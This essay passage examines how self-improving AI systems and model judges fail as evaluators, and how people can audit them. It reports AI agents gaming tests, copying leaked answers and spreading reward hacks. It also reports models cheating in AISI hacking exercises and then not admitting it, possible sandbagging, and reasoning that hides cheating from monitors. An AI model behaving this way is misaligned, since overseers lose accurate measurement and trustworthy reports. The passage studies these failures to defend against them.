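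They also checked the scoring rules without using human ratings. A model deliberately made some outputs worse and reworded others without changing their quality. A good rule should lower the scores of the damaged outputs and leave the scores of the reworded ones almost unchanged. This is a cheap way to find a poorly designed rule, but the model has to identify correctly what would make an output worse, and it won't test for a fault that it classifies as a strength.

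### An error shared with the answer key

Suppose a system that answers questions about employment contracts wrongly counts only working days in notice periods. It answers 85% of questions correctly, gets 10% wrong because of this error, and gets the other 5% wrong by chance. The system also writes the answer key, which contains the same error but no others. Those 10% are therefore marked correct, and the system scores 95% on its own test.

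Further training then reduces the chance errors to 1%. The table also shows a version that has learnt the correct rule:

| Version | Score on its own test | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95% | 85% |
| After training | 99% | 89% |
| After training, with the belief corrected | 89% | 99% |

The test correctly measures a four-point gain from training, but it overstates accuracy by ten points both before and after. After training, the score implies that 1 answer in 100 is wrong, when 11 are. Writing more questions wouldn't help, because the new answers would contain the same mistake.

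The corrected version gives the right answer to the ten questions in every 100 that the key has wrong. Those answers are marked wrong, so its score falls to 89%, and a developer who keeps whichever version scores highest would reject it. Using another model to write the key helps only if that model doesn't share the mistaken belief, and the panel of 32 judges showed how often models make the same mistakes.

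### Agents that improve against a model's judgement

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a similar failure in commercial use. Over several months, Wahi ran systems in which one model repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions and kept the version that scored best. A judge model supplied many of the scores. Nine of the ten test sets covered contracts and other legal documents, and the tenth covered code quality.

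In one set, a data-processing fault had reversed some human labels, so an agreement that lacked required tax clauses counted as acceptable. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses and lost marks for it. The model rewriting the agent's instructions responded by deleting the tax rules, which raised the agent's score but made its work worse.

Wahi counts eleven kinds of failure, although the catalogue lists twelve, and groups them by where the error arose:

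| Source of error | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | It gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a program that would run out of memory and stop | A human expert gave the program 1 |
| Scoring software | It recorded a 3 whenever it could not read the judge's answer | An empty rubric beat the real one |
| Answer key | It required agents to report an ordinary full stop as a serious breach | No honest agent could pass that case |
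| Agent being tested | It found saved results and copied the expected answers | It scored 100%, against 68% without access to them |

A model had replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder, so the judge wrote prose without any scores. The software then filled in a 3 for every quality. Human scores happened to be closer to 3 than to the judge's usual ratings, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the empty rubric.

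In another case, the model rewriting the agent's instructions detected that the judge gave higher scores to explanations containing certain technical terms. It added an instruction to use those terms in every explanation. The agent's score for reasoning rose from 23% to 80%, but it was no better at finding problems in contracts.

Wahi rewrote the rubric for the judge of computer code four times without improving its performance. Wahi then kept the rubric the same but made the judge explain its reasons before giving a score. Exact agreement with the reference scores rose from 23 of 54 programs (42.6%) to 28 (51.9%). The original rubric had matched on 25, so the net gain was only three programs. Wahi concludes that restricting what a judge can do works better than giving it advice, but such a small difference is weak evidence for that.

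### Fixed checks that a judge cannot overrule

Wahi's remedy is to treat the judge as an adviser and give the final say to five fixed safeguards:

- **Sealed tests.** The agent runs without access to files that might contain the answers.
- **Separate roles.** One model diagnoses failures, another drafts changes and a third reviews them, but none of them can apply a change.
- **Mechanical limits.** A program rejects changes that are too large, break the output format or tell the agent to read files.
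- **Held-out cases.** The models never see these cases or the agent's answers to them, and the system records only the overall pass rate.
- **Canary cases.** No honest agent can pass them, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. The case about the full stop gave Wahi the idea.

In about 50 rounds, the safeguards blocked or reversed 13 changes. The reviewing model had approved six of these before tests showed that they made the agent worse. One of the six cut the agent's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The total slightly overstates how much the safeguards caught, because it includes the empty rubric, which Wahi says elsewhere only a human audit caught.

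The system's fixed rule is to keep a change only if the pass rate doesn't fall, but in the two sets of open-ended contract work, a judge model determines which answers pass. A change that helps answers pass without making them better could therefore be kept if the reviewing model didn't catch it.

All the models came from one family, Wahi ran each test only once, and most sets had fewer than 20 cases. The best evidence of real improvement comes from the largest set, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 points, or two cases, on 19 held-out ones. Repeating an unchanged test could move the result by one case. For 39 of the 54 programs, the "correct" scores came from a model that Wahi had adjusted to match experts. The study's evidence that these failures happen is therefore stronger than its evidence on how well the remedies work.

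### When one accepted cheat leads to more

Agents also cheat in professionally run tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI gave five leading models hacking exercises in simulated computer systems. Each model made 475 attempts and cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of them, for example by searching for the answer online or attacking systems outside the exercise. These are minimum figures, because the model that monitored the attempts may have missed some cheating.

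When asked afterwards, models that had cheated on cybersecurity evaluations named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. A system that grades its own work could easily count this cheating as success.

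Agents may copy reward hacks from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents worked on programming problems that each had one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, and agents could pass it only by writing code that the instructions forbade. They could also report the fault.

Among agents using one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

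In later rounds, agents could read their teammates' code and see whether the tests had accepted it. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Cheating spread even when the cheat was rejected. In one experiment a reviewing model approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat still cheated, because they had learned from the code how to pass.

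Cheating also sometimes carried over to new problems. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen no earlier work on their first problem. New agents that took over with only written notes cheated 39% of the time. In networks of 256 agents, one planted cheater was enough for cheating to reach 30% within a few rounds, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem.

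These agents were copying what they had read, and their parameters never changed. Vaid also cites earlier studies in which models learnt reward hacking during training and then did it on unrelated tasks. In a self-improving system, an accepted cheat could spread both ways, because the system may show accepted work to other agents and train on it.

Claude Opus 5.5 resisted the effect, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating, especially early on. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, compared with only 12 after one warning and two after a second. But once a cheat had passed the tests, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so the rates in ordinary use could be very different.

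### Models that recognise a test

A test can also mislead if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual. Model-written tests contain many clues. Anthropic found that Petri's auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people do in real chats, and asked nearly six times as many questions per message. Some conversations included dates that the tested model could recognise as past.

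The story in a test can also influence a model. In one Petri scenario, a company was dumping clean water into the ocean, and the documents said this was safe but that the company wanted to keep it quiet. Models sometimes tried to report the company anyway. They may have been reacting to the kind of story rather than to any wrongdoing.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two ways to make models less likely to recognize a test. Researchers rewrote the scenarios with more everyday detail, and a second model checked each of the auditor's messages and asked for a rewrite if it seemed unrealistic. For the typical Claude model, the rewritten scenarios alone cut signs of test recognition by 22%, the checking model alone by 37%, and the two together by 47%. The measure counts only cases in which a model writes that it suspects a test, so unstated suspicion could be more common.

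Greater realism also meant that opportunities to misbehave appeared later in the conversation, among ordinary material, and some models missed them. As a result, several models scored lower for taking drastic action on their own initiative, which a developer could mistake for better behaviour.

Later, Anthropic gave the auditor instructions, tools and code from actual use. In scenarios designed to tempt models into reward hacking, a judge mistook the auditor's version for the real one 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%. For very dramatic scenarios, the task itself remained the main sign that they were artificial.

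Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* summarises Anthropic's 2026 risk report. Anthropic accepts that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. It also warns that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, for instance to improve its chances of release or to avoid some monitoring.

Monitoring models after release would be one safeguard, but that is getting harder too. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that help a monitor catch misbehaviour are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

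### Would people do any better?

One argument for automated testing is that people make mistakes too. Experts in the EuroExec study often disagreed about which answer was better, and human-written unit tests have rejected correct code. People also can't read as much output as these systems produce. Petri's first trial produced 7,770 conversations. If each had 20,000 tokens, or roughly 15,000 words, one person would need about an hour to read each conversation and nearly four working years to read them all.

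Human reviewers need to make different mistakes from the judge, but they don't need to be more accurate than it or read every answer. In the employment-law example, the shared belief makes 10% of the answers wrong, so a random sample of 29 answers has a 95% chance of containing at least one of these errors. If the reviewer overlooks three in ten such errors, a sample of 42 gives the same chance of catching one. The system's own test would not catch any of them, even with 10,000 questions.

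This works less well for rare errors. If the mistaken belief affects only 1% of answers, even a perfect reviewer needs to check 299 answers to have a 95% chance of finding one that is wrong. It also fails if the reviewer holds the same belief. Models learn from human writing, so they can pick up popular misconceptions that an ordinary reviewer shares. Somebody then has to consult the law or a legal specialist.

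### The work that remains for people

People have long supplied the outside judgement that self-improving programs lack. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules, relied heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*). With today's systems, people can set the criteria, audit random samples, keep some tests secret and approve changes to the evaluator.

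Setting criteria takes little time compared with grading, and people are still better at parts of it. Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios but good at producing variations on one that a person had written. Letting a model choose the questions can also bias the test. When Gupta and colleagues asked models to write political questions, GPT-5's were largely neutral, but some other models' were not. Even clear criteria wouldn't correct the employment-law system unless they happened to explain how to count notice periods.

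Auditing a random sample of conversations can find that error. Petri lets researchers sort conversations by the judge's score and read the most alarming ones. This quickly finds bad behaviour that the judge flagged, but misses whatever it wrongly scored as harmless. Anthropic therefore also recommends reading a representative sample.

Secret tests can measure progress repeatedly without new grading each time. Their answer key must come from an independent source, because a secret test written by the employment-law system would still give it 99%. The answers must also be secure, since Wahi's agents read any they could find. Scores alone can reveal information about the test if developers use them to choose between many versions of a system, so the test gradually becomes part of the training.

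Vaid describes a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor could detect reward hacking by reading a model's reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, models trained heavily this way kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid it. A monitor is more likely to remain useful if developers keep it out of training.

Approving changes to the evaluator is the role least affected by the volume of output, because such changes are few. A person who looked at the new rubric before Wahi's system adopted it would have seen that it was empty. But reading a change isn't always enough. Wahi's reviewing model approved six changes that looked sound but made the agent worse, and a human reader could make the same mistake. Before approving a new evaluator, a developer can also run it on outputs that experts have already graded and look at every case where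 its verdict differs from the old evaluator's.

Chen and colleagues found that in nearly all the research they surveyed, people still audit the results and control what goes into use. Few systems rewrite their own definition of "better" without human review. In such a system, the employment-law mistake could enter the answers, the answer key and the rule for choosing the next version, and nobody would be in a position to notice it.
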